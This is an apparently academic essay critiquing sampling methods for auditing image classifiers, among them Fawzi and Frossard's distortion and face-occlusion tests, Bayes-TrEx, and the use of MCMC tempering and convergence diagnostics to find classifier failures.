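The sampled errors are better evidence, because if a slight distortion changes the label a network gives a photograph, that shows a real weakness whatever the average. All four networks labelled a distorted kite a vulture. A gyromitra, which is a wrinkled mushroom, was labelled a hen by three networks and a cock by the fourth. According to the paper, the distorted mushroom does look like a hen. The networks labelled a white wolf an Arctic fox or a Samoyed, a white breed of dog. Each network gave the lampshade a different label: sea slug, necklace, soap dispenser and goblet.

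Fawzi and Frossard infer from the lampshade picture that the networks make too little use of context, since lampshades and sea slugs appear in very different surroundings. That is a reasonable guess from one photograph, but testing it would require changing the surroundings while keeping the object the same. They also infer from the wolf picture that the networks rely heavily on the shape of the nose to tell similar animals apart. But the distortion moves the ears, eyes and outline as well as the nose, so any of these changes could have caused the new label. One could test this by distorting only the control points around the nose, and then all the others while keeping the nose fixed.

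### Covered faces

Fawzi and Frossard tested VGG-Face, a network that recognises people from photographs, by blacking out three rectangles on each face. They used the Metropolis algorithm to move the rectangles' corners, running it for 1,000 iterations with normally distributed steps of standard deviation 5 in each coordinate. They found that fairly small rectangles could change who the network identified. It labelled a partly covered Aamir Khan as Craig Robinson, and a partly covered Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn.

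They warn that intruders could use such weaknesses to pass as someone else. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a few boxes can stop the network from recognising a person. The sampler looked for any wrong label, but an intruder usually needs a particular one. A search for that label would have to favour high confidence in the chosen identity instead of low confidence in the correct one.

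A thousand steps isn't many for twelve coordinates. If the chain accepted every proposal, a corner would typically end up 5 × √1000, or about 158 pixels, from its starting point along each axis. If it accepted a quarter of them, the distance would be about 79 pixels. VGG-Face takes pictures 224 pixels wide, so a box may never have crossed the picture, and the boxes' final positions could still depend on where they started.

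Auditors can check for this by running several chains from different starting points and comparing the results. The paper doesn't mention such a comparison, and it doesn't report the acceptance rate, the length of the burn-in or any measure of how similar successive samples are. For the digits and photographs, it also omits the number of iterations and the step size. None of the experiments includes a comparison with a simpler search. For the faces, the obvious one would be to draw 1,000 sets of boxes from the prior and count how many change the label.

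### Does the network rely on the nose?

Fawzi and Frossard report that a fairly small box on the nose changed the label in many cases, and they suggest that the nose is an important feature for the network. They don't say how often this happened, or how often a box of the same size elsewhere on the face also changed the label.

Boxes may land on the nose just because it is near the middle of the picture. If two opposite corners of a rectangle are equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, the rectangle has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of covering the centre, which must lie between the corners both horizontally and vertically. The chance that at least one of three such rectangles covers the centre is then 58%. For a point a tenth of the way in from the top and left edges, it is only 9%. The printed prior, with σ = 2000, is almost flat and would produce similar boxes, so many samples would have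 a covered nose even if noses had no effect on the network's output. If the experiments actually used σ² = 2000, the boxes would be smaller and would cover the nose by chance less often.

The three boxes also act together, so the picture doesn't show which of them changed the label. For example, the label may have changed only because a second box hid an eye.

A controlled test places a box of fixed size at every position and compares the results over many faces. Sáez Trigueros, Meng and Hartnett (2017) did this with a different face network in *Enhancing Convolutional Neural Networks for Face Recognition with Occlusion Maps*. They used 1,000 pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, aligned so that the facial features were in about the same places, and boxes of three sizes, the smallest 20 by 20 pixels. For each position, they recorded the share of faces that the network got wrong with the box there.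 The middle of the face was among the most sensitive regions. They suggest this is because the training pictures included faces turned to the side, in which the middle of the face usually remains visible and the outer parts may not.

John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, came closer to the original experiment because they used VGG-Face itself, after further training on celebrity photographs. They moved a 15-by-15-pixel patch over each face, recorded how far confidence in the correct identity fell, and transferred the results to a standard frontal face to average them over many people. The triangle formed by the eyes and nose mattered most, and the mouth and chin mattered less. The nose stood out only after they divided each point's total by the number of times the patch had covered it. This correction is sensible because their method placed fewer measuring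 points on the nose than on the sides of the face.

Other evidence suggests that the eyes matter more. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (2016), VGG-Face had difficulty recognising people in sunglasses. *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021) compared nine kinds of covering on other networks. Covering the eyes lowered accuracy considerably, and much more than covering the mouth did. The researchers concluded that the eyes carry more information about identity than the nose or mouth.

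Borsukiewicz, Klein, Samhi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, estimated the importance of each pixel from the inner workings of nine face networks instead of by covering parts of the picture. In a network trained on the VGG-Face data, 21% of the most important 1% of pixels lay on the nose, compared with 11% of all pixels that contributed to recognition. Under 3% of the top group lay on the two eyes together, but eyes are much smaller than noses in a photograph. Almost half lay on general areas such as the cheeks and forehead. To check the method, they blacked out the top 1% of pixels identified on one network, and the similarity between two pictures of the same person fell by an average of 0.115 across the nine networks. Blacking out the same number of random pixels lowered it by 0.029.

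So the original guess was partly right. VGG-Face uses the nose, but it also depends on the eyes, and the 2016 samples alone couldn't have shown how much each contributes.

### How many images does the average need?

Fawzi and Frossard support their scores with a theorem on sample size. Its first part, which requires M ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²) images, is correct. To prove it, they average the N confidences for each image, which leaves M numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality applies to these numbers because they draw the images independently.

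This requires fresh settings for each image. If an auditor drew one setting and applied it to every image, the M numbers would all depend on that setting and would not be independent. Suppose a classifier fails on every image under half of all settings and on no image under the rest, so ρ is 0.5. With a single shared setting, the estimate would be 0 or 1, however many images the auditor used.

The second part replaces M with the product NM when the prior is the same for every image. It fails because two confidences for the same photograph are usually similar. A photograph that is hard under one distortion tends to be hard under another. Even if the terms were "pairwise independent", as claimed in the proof, that wouldn't be enough, because Hoeffding's inequality requires them to be mutually independent.

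A simple counterexample is a classifier that always has full confidence in the correct label on half of all images and zero confidence in it on the other half. Its ρ is 0.5. With M = 1 and N = 1,000,000, the estimate is 1 if the auditor draws an image from the first half and 0 otherwise, so the error is always 0.5. According to the theorem, the error should be below 0.0014 with 95% probability.

The variance of the estimate shows what additional settings can achieve:

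variance of the estimate = (variance of μ(x) between images) / M + (average variance within an image) / (NM)

Increasing N, the number of settings per image, shrinks only the second term. Once that term is small, the only way to improve the estimate is to add images. The same problem occurs in tests of language models when several questions refer to one passage, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that treat such related questions as a group. Here, each image with its N settings is a group.

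At 95% confidence, the two versions of the theorem give very different margins of error:

| Experiment | M | N | Margin using M | Margin using NM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.043 | ±0.0014 |
| Photographs | 200 | 100 | ±0.096 | ±0.0096 |

Even the paper's theorem allows only the wider margin for the digits, because their prior depends on the image. The theorem would allow the narrower margin for the photographs, but that margin is ten times too small to be a guarantee. According to the paper, values of N and M around 100 give very accurate estimates, but the valid margin with M = 100 is ±0.14.

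### Is 0.62 really lower than 0.68?

Fawzi and Frossard consider VGG-CNN-S slightly less robust than the other three networks and attribute this to its having fewer layers. With the valid margin of ±0.096, the intervals around 0.62 and 0.68 run from 0.52 to 0.72 and from 0.58 to 0.78, so they overlap for most of their length. The difference would be beyond doubt if the margin were ±0.0096.

That doesn't mean the networks are equal. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible set of confidences, so its margin is usually wider than necessary. We can get a narrower margin from the scores. Numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.62 can't have a variance above 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236, so with 200 images the standard error is at most about 0.034. For 0.68 it is at most about 0.033. If the two networks were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference could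 be as high as 0.048. At that value, the difference of 0.06 would be 1.3 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

The comparison could be much sharper if all four networks saw the same 200 photographs. Some photographs are hard for every network, and this shared difficulty cancels when one subtracts the two scores image by image. The standard error of the difference is then

√(a² + b² − 2rab)

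where a and b are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the networks' scores on individual images. Even with the largest possible standard errors, a correlation of about 0.6 would make the difference of 0.06 significant at the 95% level. A correlation that high is quite likely between networks trained on the same photographs, but the paper doesn't give it or say whether the networks shared their test images.

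*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends publishing the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations whenever two models are compared on the same test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, in controlled comparisons of language models, combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers let researchers detect differences several times smaller. Fawzi and Frossard already averaged over 100 settings per photograph, and they could have calculated the paired standard error from the confidences they collected.

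The same calculation gives stronger support to the results of the digit experiment. The spatial transformer raised CNN-1's score for mild changes from 0.90 to 0.96. The Hoeffding intervals for these scores overlap slightly, but with 1,000 digits the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.011, even if the two scores came from separate sets of images, so the gain is more than five standard errors. For medium changes, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the Hoeffding intervals don't overlap.

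Even a reliable difference between VGG-CNN-S and the other networks wouldn't show that depth caused it. VGG-19 has three more layers than VGG-16 but the same score. The deeper networks may also have been more accurate on undistorted photographs, which would raise their scores even if distortion harmed all four equally.

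## How can the search be aimed at confident errors or ambiguous images?

Fawzi and Frossard's target multiplies the prior by one minus the classifier's confidence in the true class. The simplest way to get more failures among the samples is to square that factor. In the earlier car example, the failure region holds 0.01% of the prior, and the classifier's confidence in "car" is 0.10 there and 0.99 everywhere else. Squaring the factor raises that region's share of the target distribution from about 0.9% to about 45%.

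| Power of the error weight | Weight × prior in the failure region | Weight × prior elsewhere | Share of samples in the failure region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 × 0.0001 = 0.000090 | 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.0100 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.81 × 0.0001 = 0.000081 | 0.0001 × 0.9999 = 0.000100 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.729 × 0.0001 = 0.000073 | 0.000001 × 0.9999 = 0.0000010 | 99% |

Squaring lowers the weight of a real failure only from 0.90 to 0.81 but divides the weight of an ordinary view by 100. If the classifier picked its labels at random, the squared weight would be the probability that it errs in both of two independent tries at the same setting.

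Samples from the squared target no longer follow the original distribution of errors. Suppose a second failure region has the same prior probability as the first, but confidence there is 0.40. It gets two thirds as many samples as the first region under the original target, but only 44% as many under the squared target. An auditor who treated these samples as representative would underestimate how often low-confidence errors occur.

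The auditor can correct for this by weighting each sample by 1/(1 − confidence). A sample in the first region then has a weight of 1.1 and a sample of an ordinary view has a weight of 100, which brings the region's share back to 0.9%. The corrected estimate is more precise than the original one. Among 1,000 independent samples from the original target, only about nine are failures, so the standard error of the share is about a third of its value. With the squared target, the standard error is about 6% of the share. At the third power the correction becomes less reliable, because only about 14 of the 1,000 samples show ordinary views.

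Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, used a similar correction to train classifiers against small changes to pixels. Their target multiplies the prior by the true-class confidence raised to the power −c, and they weight each sample by the confidence raised to the power c. The multiplier in the target is almost the same at confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999, but it strongly favors the worst failures. With c = 4, it is 10,000 times as large at a confidence of 0.01 as at 0.10, whereas the squared error weight differs by a factor of only 1.2.

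A power can also direct the search towards one particular wrong label, such as the identity an intruder wants to assume. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) raise the probability of the chosen label to a power and multiply it by a distribution over pictures of one subject, such as a particular corgi. To build this distribution, they train a diffusion model on a few photographs of the dog and use it to generate the dog in new poses, viewpoints and surroundings. They report that this fools classifiers into giving the chosen label more often than a search around a single photograph does.

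### Searching among whole images

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes-TrEx*, choose target softmax values, such as 0.5 for "corgi" and 0.5 for "bread", and then sample images that produce them, without starting from a labelled photograph. Their chains move through latent variables, the inputs that determine which image a renderer or generator produces, so a chain can in principle reach any image the program can make.

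Their rendered images come from CLEVR, a standard set of scenes with cubes, cylinders and spheres. The latent variables describe the objects, including their positions and colours, and the researchers defined the prior by hand. The proposals change positions by normally distributed steps and usually leave colours unchanged.

They also tested classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST and of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small greyscale pictures in ten classes. Nobody can write down the prior over such pictures, so they trained generators to imitate the collections. Each generator turns five numbers, which have a standard normal prior, into a 28-by-28-pixel picture. The chain therefore moves through five dimensions instead of 784, one per pixel.

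They used two kinds of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and restore pictures, and the pictures it generates tend to be blurred. A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces sharper pictures because its generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones.

### Why the chain can't aim at an exact confidence

A random walk can't sample from the obvious target, which equals the prior wherever the classifier gives exactly the chosen softmax values and is zero everywhere else. Suppose the chosen confidence in "car" is 0.5, and confidence falls smoothly from 0.99 to 0.10 as the camera moves from 50° to 60°. It equals 0.5 at a single azimuth, and a normally distributed step has zero probability of landing exactly there. The target density is zero at all other azimuths, so the acceptance ratio can't show which of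 them are closer. Samplers that follow the gradient of the target fail too, because the gradient is also zero.

Booth and colleagues therefore accept values close to the chosen one. They imagine a noisy reading u of the classifier's confidence in class i, normally distributed around the real value p_i with standard deviation σ, and sample the latent variables z that could have produced the reading u*. The target is then

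p(z) · exp(−(p_i − u*)² / (2σ²))

where p(z) is the prior over the latent variables. As σ shrinks, this approaches the exact target and becomes harder to sample. As σ grows, it approaches the prior. All their experiments use σ = 0.05. For images that the classifier confidently puts in class i, they set u* = 1, which gives these weights:

| Confidence in the chosen class | Weight compared with a confidence of 1 |
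|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.0003 |
| 0.50 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.01 | 7 × 10⁻⁸⁶ |

This removes the problem of small doubts. Say an auditor is looking for cars that the classifier confidently calls vans, and its confidence in "van" is 0.90 in the failure region and 0.01 for every other view. Nearly all of the target probability then lies in the failure region, even if that region has only a millionth of the prior probability.

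The chain also gets strong guidance wherever confidence varies. For example, a move that raises confidence in the chosen class from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the weight by 51. The chain still gets no guidance where confidence is flat. The steep weights make it hard for the chain to leave a region it has found, because it almost never accepts a step down to a confidence of 0.50.

A fixed σ has a different effect in each search, because the share of images near the chosen confidence varies. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020), a related method for testing robots, first sets that share, α, then makes σ just large enough that a fraction α of the prior lies within √3σ of the chosen value. With u* = 1 and σ = 0.05, α would be the share of images with a confidence above about 0.91. This rule doesn't depend on the units of measurement, but choosing α requires a rough estimate of the failure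 rate. An auditor who sets α to 1% when only 0.01% of the prior fails will get mostly correct classifications.

Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, had already tried a looser version. Instead of normal noise, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of probabilities that sum to one. They tested it on a network trained to classify drawings of a triangle on top of a rectangle as houses or rockets. Three numbers determine each drawing. When they asked for an even split, the average confidence was 51.0%, and when they asked for confident houses or confident rockets, it was 94.9% for each. With their setting for the even split, a drawing classified at 0.9 against 0.1 still has about a seventieth of the weight of an evenly split one, whereas the normal version with σ = 0.05 makes such a drawing practically impossible.

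### The formula for ambiguous images

For images on which the classifier is torn between classes i and j, Booth and colleagues use two noisy readings. The first is the difference |p_i − p_j|, which should be close to 0. The second is the smaller of p_i and p_j minus the largest softmax value of any other class, which should be close to 0.5. The target is

p(z) · exp(−(p_i − p_j)² / (2σ₁²)) · exp(−(min(p_i, p_j) − max p_k − 0.5)² / (2σ₂²))

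where k runs over all the other classes.

The first condition isn't enough, because the classifier can have equal confidence in two classes without being in doubt. For example, it might give a clear picture of a 3 zero confidence for both 1 and 7. The second reading can reach 0.5 only if i and j share all the probability.

The same approach works for other patterns of classifier output. To find images that could be any digit, the search targeted a difference near 0 between the largest and smallest softmax values. The resulting images were blurred and unrealistic. When the target moved in steps of 0.1 from full confidence in an 8 to full confidence in a 9, the lower loop of the digit gradually shrank to a stroke.

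### Confident errors from a missing class

If a chain can turn one digit into another, the auditor doesn't know the correct label of a sampled image. When the target is confidence in "4", most samples will be good pictures of a 4. Booth and colleagues solve this by leaving the target class out of the data distribution. For example, if no scene can contain a cube, every confident answer of "one cube" is an error, and nobody has to label the samples. The 2020 paper had proposed this as future work.

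In one sampled scene of three cylinders and two spheres, the CLEVR classifier was 93.5% confident that there was one cube. Removing a shiny red cylinder lowered that confidence to 29.0%. For the digits and clothes, the researchers trained separate GANs, each on nine of the ten classes. The classifiers then mistook some thin 8s for 1s, some 6s and 9s for 4s, and some chunky shoes for bags.

The guarantee is strong for CLEVR, where the researchers control which objects appear, but weaker for digits. A GAN that has never seen a 4 can still produce a 9 with an open top, which many people would read as a 4. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that a person might make some of the same mistakes, so someone needs to look at these samples before counting them as errors.

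An auditor who starts from a labelled image can search for confident errors without leaving out a class. The target can be a confidence near 1 in whichever wrong class scores highest, which excludes images on which the classifier is merely unsure.

Booth and colleagues also searched images that left out a class and included something the classifier hadn't been trained on. In scenes with cones but no cubes, they found cones that the classifier confidently counted as cubes. They trained another classifier on five kinds of clothing and tested it on the other five, and it confidently mistook some bags for ankle boots. They point out that no bag in the test set was classified as an ankle boot. But that result seems to come from a classifier trained on all ten classes, including bags, so it doesn't show that the test set missed a weakness in the five-class classifier.

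### Did the samples have the confidence they asked for?

The CLEVR renderer doesn't supply gradients, so Booth and colleagues used the random-walk Metropolis algorithm with it. They stopped each search after 500 samples, which took about half an hour at 3.75 seconds per sample. For the digits and clothes, they took 2,000 samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to compute its moves. These searches took about 39 and 65 minutes on one graphics card.

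The table gives the lowest and highest average confidence across the searches of each kind, where the target was always 1:

| Search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in a class | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.983 to 0.999 | 0.892 to 0.943 |
| Same, with the class left out | 0.953 to 0.990 | 0.886 to 0.971, one failure | 0.545 to 0.972 |
| Same, with unfamiliar classes | 0.976 to 0.995 | 0.991 to 0.995 | 0.921 to 0.983 |

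The search that failed was the one for clothes that the classifier mistakes for trousers. The 0.545 came from a search for scenes without cylinders that the classifier would confidently label as containing two. With σ = 0.05, a confidence of 0.545 has about 10⁻¹⁸ times the weight of a confidence of 1. The researchers did find some confident errors of this kind, so their chains had probably not converged when the runs ended.

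Booth and colleagues take the close match in the other searches as a sign that the sampler worked. The match does show that the chains reached images of the right kind, but it can't show how much of the target they covered, because a chain that found one such image and stayed near it would get the same average. Booth and colleagues list estimating coverage as future work.

They also acknowledge that they chose the stopping points by rule of thumb and by how much computation would be needed. Their method is limited to latent spaces with few dimensions. Generators such as VAEs and GANs may not reproduce the full variety of the data, and training them for large images takes a lot of computation.

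### Ambiguous digits, and a check on the sampler

Ten digits form 45 possible pairs, and Booth and colleagues found ambiguous images for 38 of them. Sampling found none for the other pairs, such as 0 and 7. The classifier gives two classes a confidence between 40% and 60% each on only 12 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and those 12 cover 10 pairs. For clothes, sampling found ambiguous images for 28 pairs, while the test set had 162 ambiguous images covering 12 pairs.

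These images came from the VAE. Searches with the GAN rarely found any. The GAN's latent space might be too hard for the chain to explore, or the classifier might rarely give ambiguous predictions for sharp images.

To find out, they trained a classifier to split its confidence evenly between two digits for every picture. A picture of a 0 is split between 0 and 1, a picture of a 1 between 1 and 2, and so on. The search, using the same GAN, now succeeded for all ten pairs. They concluded that the sampler was not at fault and that the original classifier rarely gives ambiguous answers for sharp pictures.

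The test was a good idea, but it was much easier than the original search. Every picture of a 0 now counted as ambiguous between 0 and 1, so the chain had to find something like a tenth of the GAN's output, whereas the original classifier may be undecided only in a thin layer between two digits. A harder test would train a classifier to be undecided about perhaps one picture in a thousand. The share of ambiguous pictures could also be estimated without a chain, by drawing pictures from the GAN at random. If none of 100,000 were ambiguous, the true share would be below about 0.003%, with 95% confidence.

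If their explanation is right, many of the images from the 38 pairs may be ambiguous because the VAE blurs them, and a scanner would seldom produce such digits. The comparison with the test set would then partly measure the generator. The CLEVR search found no ambiguous scenes either. Booth and colleagues suspect that the classifier there is overconfident, since it is right only about 60% of the time.

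Other researchers find ambiguous images without a Markov chain. *Mimicry*, the method in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), starts from a generated picture and blends its latent variables with those of the second most likely class until the classifier is undecided. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses a binary search to find how much blending changes the label. Both methods produce individual pictures near a decision boundary, but neither has a target distribution, so how often each kind of picture appears in the results depends on the starting pictures and the search rule.

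### A more accurate model with worse confident answers

Booth and colleagues used the same search to compare two networks trained to read digits in photographs of house numbers. One had also been adapted to MNIST with a technique called ADDA, using MNIST digits without their labels. The adapted network classified 71% of MNIST digits correctly, and the other classified 61% correctly.

They then sampled images that each network classified with high confidence, and labelled 100 per network by hand, ten for each digit. On these images the adapted network was right only 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the other network. They concluded that adaptation had made the network more overconfident.

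The eight-point difference is only about 1.3 standard errors even if the images were independent, and images from a chain usually are not. One digit may also explain the difference. In the samples the paper shows, every image that the adapted network confidently called a 1 was really a 0. If the same was true of the ten that were labelled, that digit accounts for ten of the network's 28 errors. A chain that stayed in one group of 0s could produce this result even if many other images that the network confidently calls a 1 really are 1s.

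The evidence that both networks are overconfident is much stronger. The average confidences reported for this experiment are all above 0.99. If they were accurate, each network would make at most about one error in 100 images, but the hand labels showed 20 errors for one network and 28 for the other.

### What counts as confident?

A target of 1 suits networks whose confidence is often close to 1. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several newer networks have confidence that is too low for their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.094 on average, compared with 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. If such a network's confidence rarely exceeds 0.8, a search with u* = 1 and σ = 0.05 gives its most confident errors almost no weight compared with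 a confidence of 1, and the chain may concentrate on a few unusual images instead.

One remedy is to rescale the network's confidences before searching. Temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number, cut ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016 on ordinary photographs. But the benefit shrank as the images became more distorted, and for another new network, EVA, rescaling widened the gap under severe distortion. Because a search for failures often leads to such images, it may be safer to define "confident" as, for example, the top tenth of the network's own confidences under the prior, which is close to what *RoCUS* does with α.

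The cut-off also affects how many confident errors are counted. In a test of a plant-health classifier, *CropCop* (2026) lists 82 wrong answers with confidence above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999.

A network's internal features may separate confident errors from confident correct answers better than its confidence does. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examined a network that estimates 3D geometry from pairs of images. The network failed on 64% of the pairs in the least confident quarter and 6% in the most confident quarter. Within the most confident quarter, however, confidence ranked a failure below a success only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model that used the network's internal features did so 82% of the time.

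The gains have been smaller for image classifiers. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that the largest softmax value is a single number, so many changes in the features just before the last layer leave it almost unchanged. Their detector removes the main directions of variation in those features and measures how far the remainder lies from training images of the predicted class. Combining this distance with confidence matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, by their main measure of ranking. The chance of ranking an error below a correct answer rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for one network, but only from 0.854 to 0.855 for another.

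Gogulapati (2026) got the opposite result with a simpler distance in *ShiftGuard*. Adding it to two measures of confidence lowered the corresponding figure from 0.924 to 0.881. The study tested only one network, trained once on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. The two results may not conflict, because Gogulapati measured the distance to the centre of the predicted class using all the features, and Shin and Kim found that such distances mostly repeat what confidence already measures.

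An auditor could use one of these detectors to decide which confident samples to label by hand first, though none of them searches for failures. The detector would miss some errors. Shin and Kim note that theirs can't recognise an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. If a thin 8 looks just like a 1, the classifier would probably misclassify it and the detector would probably miss the error.

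## How does a chain reach separate failure regions, and do gradients help?

A classifier can fail in several unconnected parts of the nuisance space. Suppose a camera moves in a half circle over a parked car, from the front bumper (0°) past the roof (90°) to the back (180°), and all angles are equally likely under the prior. The classifier fails on views from above (80° to 100°) and from behind (160° to 180°). Its confidence in "car" is 0.10 in both regions and 0.9999 everywhere else. The target distribution, again the prior multiplied by 1 − confidence, has half of its probability in each region and almost none between them.

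A Metropolis chain that starts at 90° and takes normal steps with a standard deviation of 5° will show only views from above until it crosses 60° of safe views to reach the rear ones. The error weight drops from 0.90 to 0.0001 at the edge of the starting region, so the chain accepts only one in 9,000 proposals to leave. Once outside, it moves at random and usually returns to the region it came from. Getting across takes about a million steps on average, compared with the 1,000 steps for which Fawzi and Frossard ran their chain on faces.

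Sharper targets make the problem worse. For example, squaring the error weight brings more failures into the samples but also raises the ratio at the edge from 9,000 to 81 million.

### Longer steps and more chains

With steps of 60°, the same chain proposes a move into the other failure region about once in 18 steps, and it always accepts the move because the two regions have equal weight. Its overall acceptance rate is only 19%, compared with 80% for the stuck chain. Shortening the steps to raise the rate to one half, as is often recommended for problems with few dimensions, would make the crossings much rarer.

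When there are many nuisance factors, a step long enough to leave one failure region will almost never land in another. A region that covers a fifth of the range of each of ten factors, for example, fills only about a ten-millionth of the nuisance space.

The usual alternative is to run several chains from scattered starting points. If the starting angles come from the prior and the steps are 5°, a chain settles in whichever region it reaches first. Every chain that starts in front of the roof views ends in them, as do half of those that start in the gap. A chain therefore has a 72% chance of ending above the car and a 28% chance of ending behind it. The chance that all chains end in the same region is 28% with four chains, 7% with eight and about 0.5% with sixteen.

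Even when the chains find both regions, the pooled samples give the wrong proportions. About 72% would show views from above, although the target gives that region only half the probability. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, warn against treating the share of chains in a region as that region's weight. In their test, eight chains split five to three between two equal peaks.

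### Tempering from the prior to the target

Tempering lowers the barrier between regions for a while. It replaces the target with

f_t(θ) = p(θ) · (1 − confidence)^t

and raises t from 0 to 1. At t = 0 this is the prior, which is easy to sample. At t = 1 it is the full target. In the example, the weights inside and outside a failure region differ by a factor of 9,000 at t = 1, 95 at t = ½ and about 10 at t = ¼. A chain with 5° steps crosses the gap in about 10,000 steps at t = ½ and in fewer than 2,000 at t = ¼.

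In the simplest version, many chains start as draws from the prior, and t rises in stages while they move. If t rises too fast, the chains get stuck in the region they reached first, and the 72% to 28% split remains. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024), a method for finding and repairing robot failures, sets t = 1 − exp(−5i/N) in round i of N, so t passes one half after 14% of the rounds. That would be much too fast for the car example unless the run was very long.

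Parallel tempering avoids the need for a schedule. It runs chains at several fixed values of t and occasionally proposes that two of them exchange settings. With w for 1 − confidence, chains at t₁ and t₂ with settings θ₁ and θ₂ accept the exchange with probability

min(1, (w(θ₂)/w(θ₁))^(t₁ − t₂))

which preserves detailed balance. The chains with low t cross the gaps and pass what they find to the chain at t = 1. Only samples from that last chain follow the target. The auditor pays for all the other chains as well.

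Tempering doesn't make a very small failure region easier to find. A chain at low t samples almost from the prior, so it will rarely land in a region that holds a millionth of the prior probability. Multilevel splitting addresses such cases.

### Can the usual diagnostics reveal a missed region?

A trace plot shows the chain's setting at every step. According to Roy (2019), in *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a good plot should look like a "hairy caterpillar". Flat stretches mean the chain is rejecting many proposals in a row, and a trend means it hasn't settled.

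R-hat compares several chains. If W is the average variance within the chains, V is the variance of their means, and each has N steps, then

R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + V/W)

R-hat is close to 1 when the chains agree. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains and an R-hat below 1.01, rather than the older threshold of 1.1, which let too many unfinished runs pass. They also split each chain in half, so R-hat rises if a chain's two halves disagree.

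The effective sample size is the number of steps divided by the autocorrelation time. Vehtari and colleagues want it to exceed 400.

These diagnostics work well in the car example if two chains are above the car and two are behind it. Each chain has a variance of about 33 square degrees, while the means of the two pairs are 80° apart, so R-hat is about 7.5. The effective sample size, when calculated by comparing the chains, is close to 2, or roughly one independent sample per region.

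If all four chains are above the car, however, every check passes even though the chains have missed half of the target distribution. The trace plots look well mixed, R-hat is 1.00, and four runs of 1,000 steps have an effective sample size of nearly 500. With four random starts, this happens about a quarter of the time.

Roy demonstrates the same failure on a target with six peaks, using four chains of 30,000 steps that all started at one peak. R-hat fell below 1.1 before step 3,000 and the chains passed two further tests for drift within a chain, but they had missed 88% of the target. A stricter R-hat threshold doesn't solve this. In *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018), five chains started at one of two peaks met a threshold of about 1.0016 after 4,100 steps without finding the other peak.

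R-hat can also miss a disagreement between chains that is present in the samples, because it is computed for one quantity at a time. In the two-peak test by Gu and colleagues, it was 5.7 for the coordinate that separated the peaks and 1.00 for the other. An auditor who checked only true-class confidence would get an R-hat near 1 even with chains in both car regions, since confidence is 0.10 in each. The auditor therefore needs to check every nuisance factor, using the sine and cosine of any angle that wraps around.

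When R-hat is high, Gu and colleagues compute it for each pair of chains and link the pairs that agree. Several groups of chains that agree closely within each group suggest separate regions, whereas many unlinked chains suggest poor mixing. But the method can only show regions that at least one chain has visited.

Roy's estimate of 88% came from a test that uses the target density as well as the samples, and the test can be adapted to classifiers. Inside the region above the car, f(θ) is 0.90/180, or 0.005 per degree. Chains confined to that region have a sample density of 1/20, or 0.05 per degree. If the chains covered the whole target, f(θ) divided by the sample density, which is 0.10, would equal Z, the average error weight under the prior. Estimating Z using independent draws from the prior would give 0.20, so the chains have missed half of the target. The test's main weakness is that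 the sample density is hard to estimate with many nuisance factors.

Even without this calculation, the angles of the independent draws would reveal the rear views, because the 738 draws that suffice to estimate μ to within 0.05 would include about 82 from each failure region. However, 738 draws would miss a region with 0.1% of the prior probability about half the time.

### The Langevin step

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) shifts each random-walk proposal in the direction in which the target density rises fastest:

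θ′ = θ + ε ∇log f(θ) + √(2ε) ξ

Here ∇log f is the gradient, the list of slopes of log f with respect to each nuisance factor, ε sets the step size, and ξ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Because the shift makes the proposal asymmetric, the chain needs the Hastings correction. It accepts with probability

min(1, f(θ′) q(θ | θ′) / (f(θ) q(θ′ | θ))), where q(b | a) is proportional to exp(−|b − a − ε ∇log f(a)|² / (4ε))

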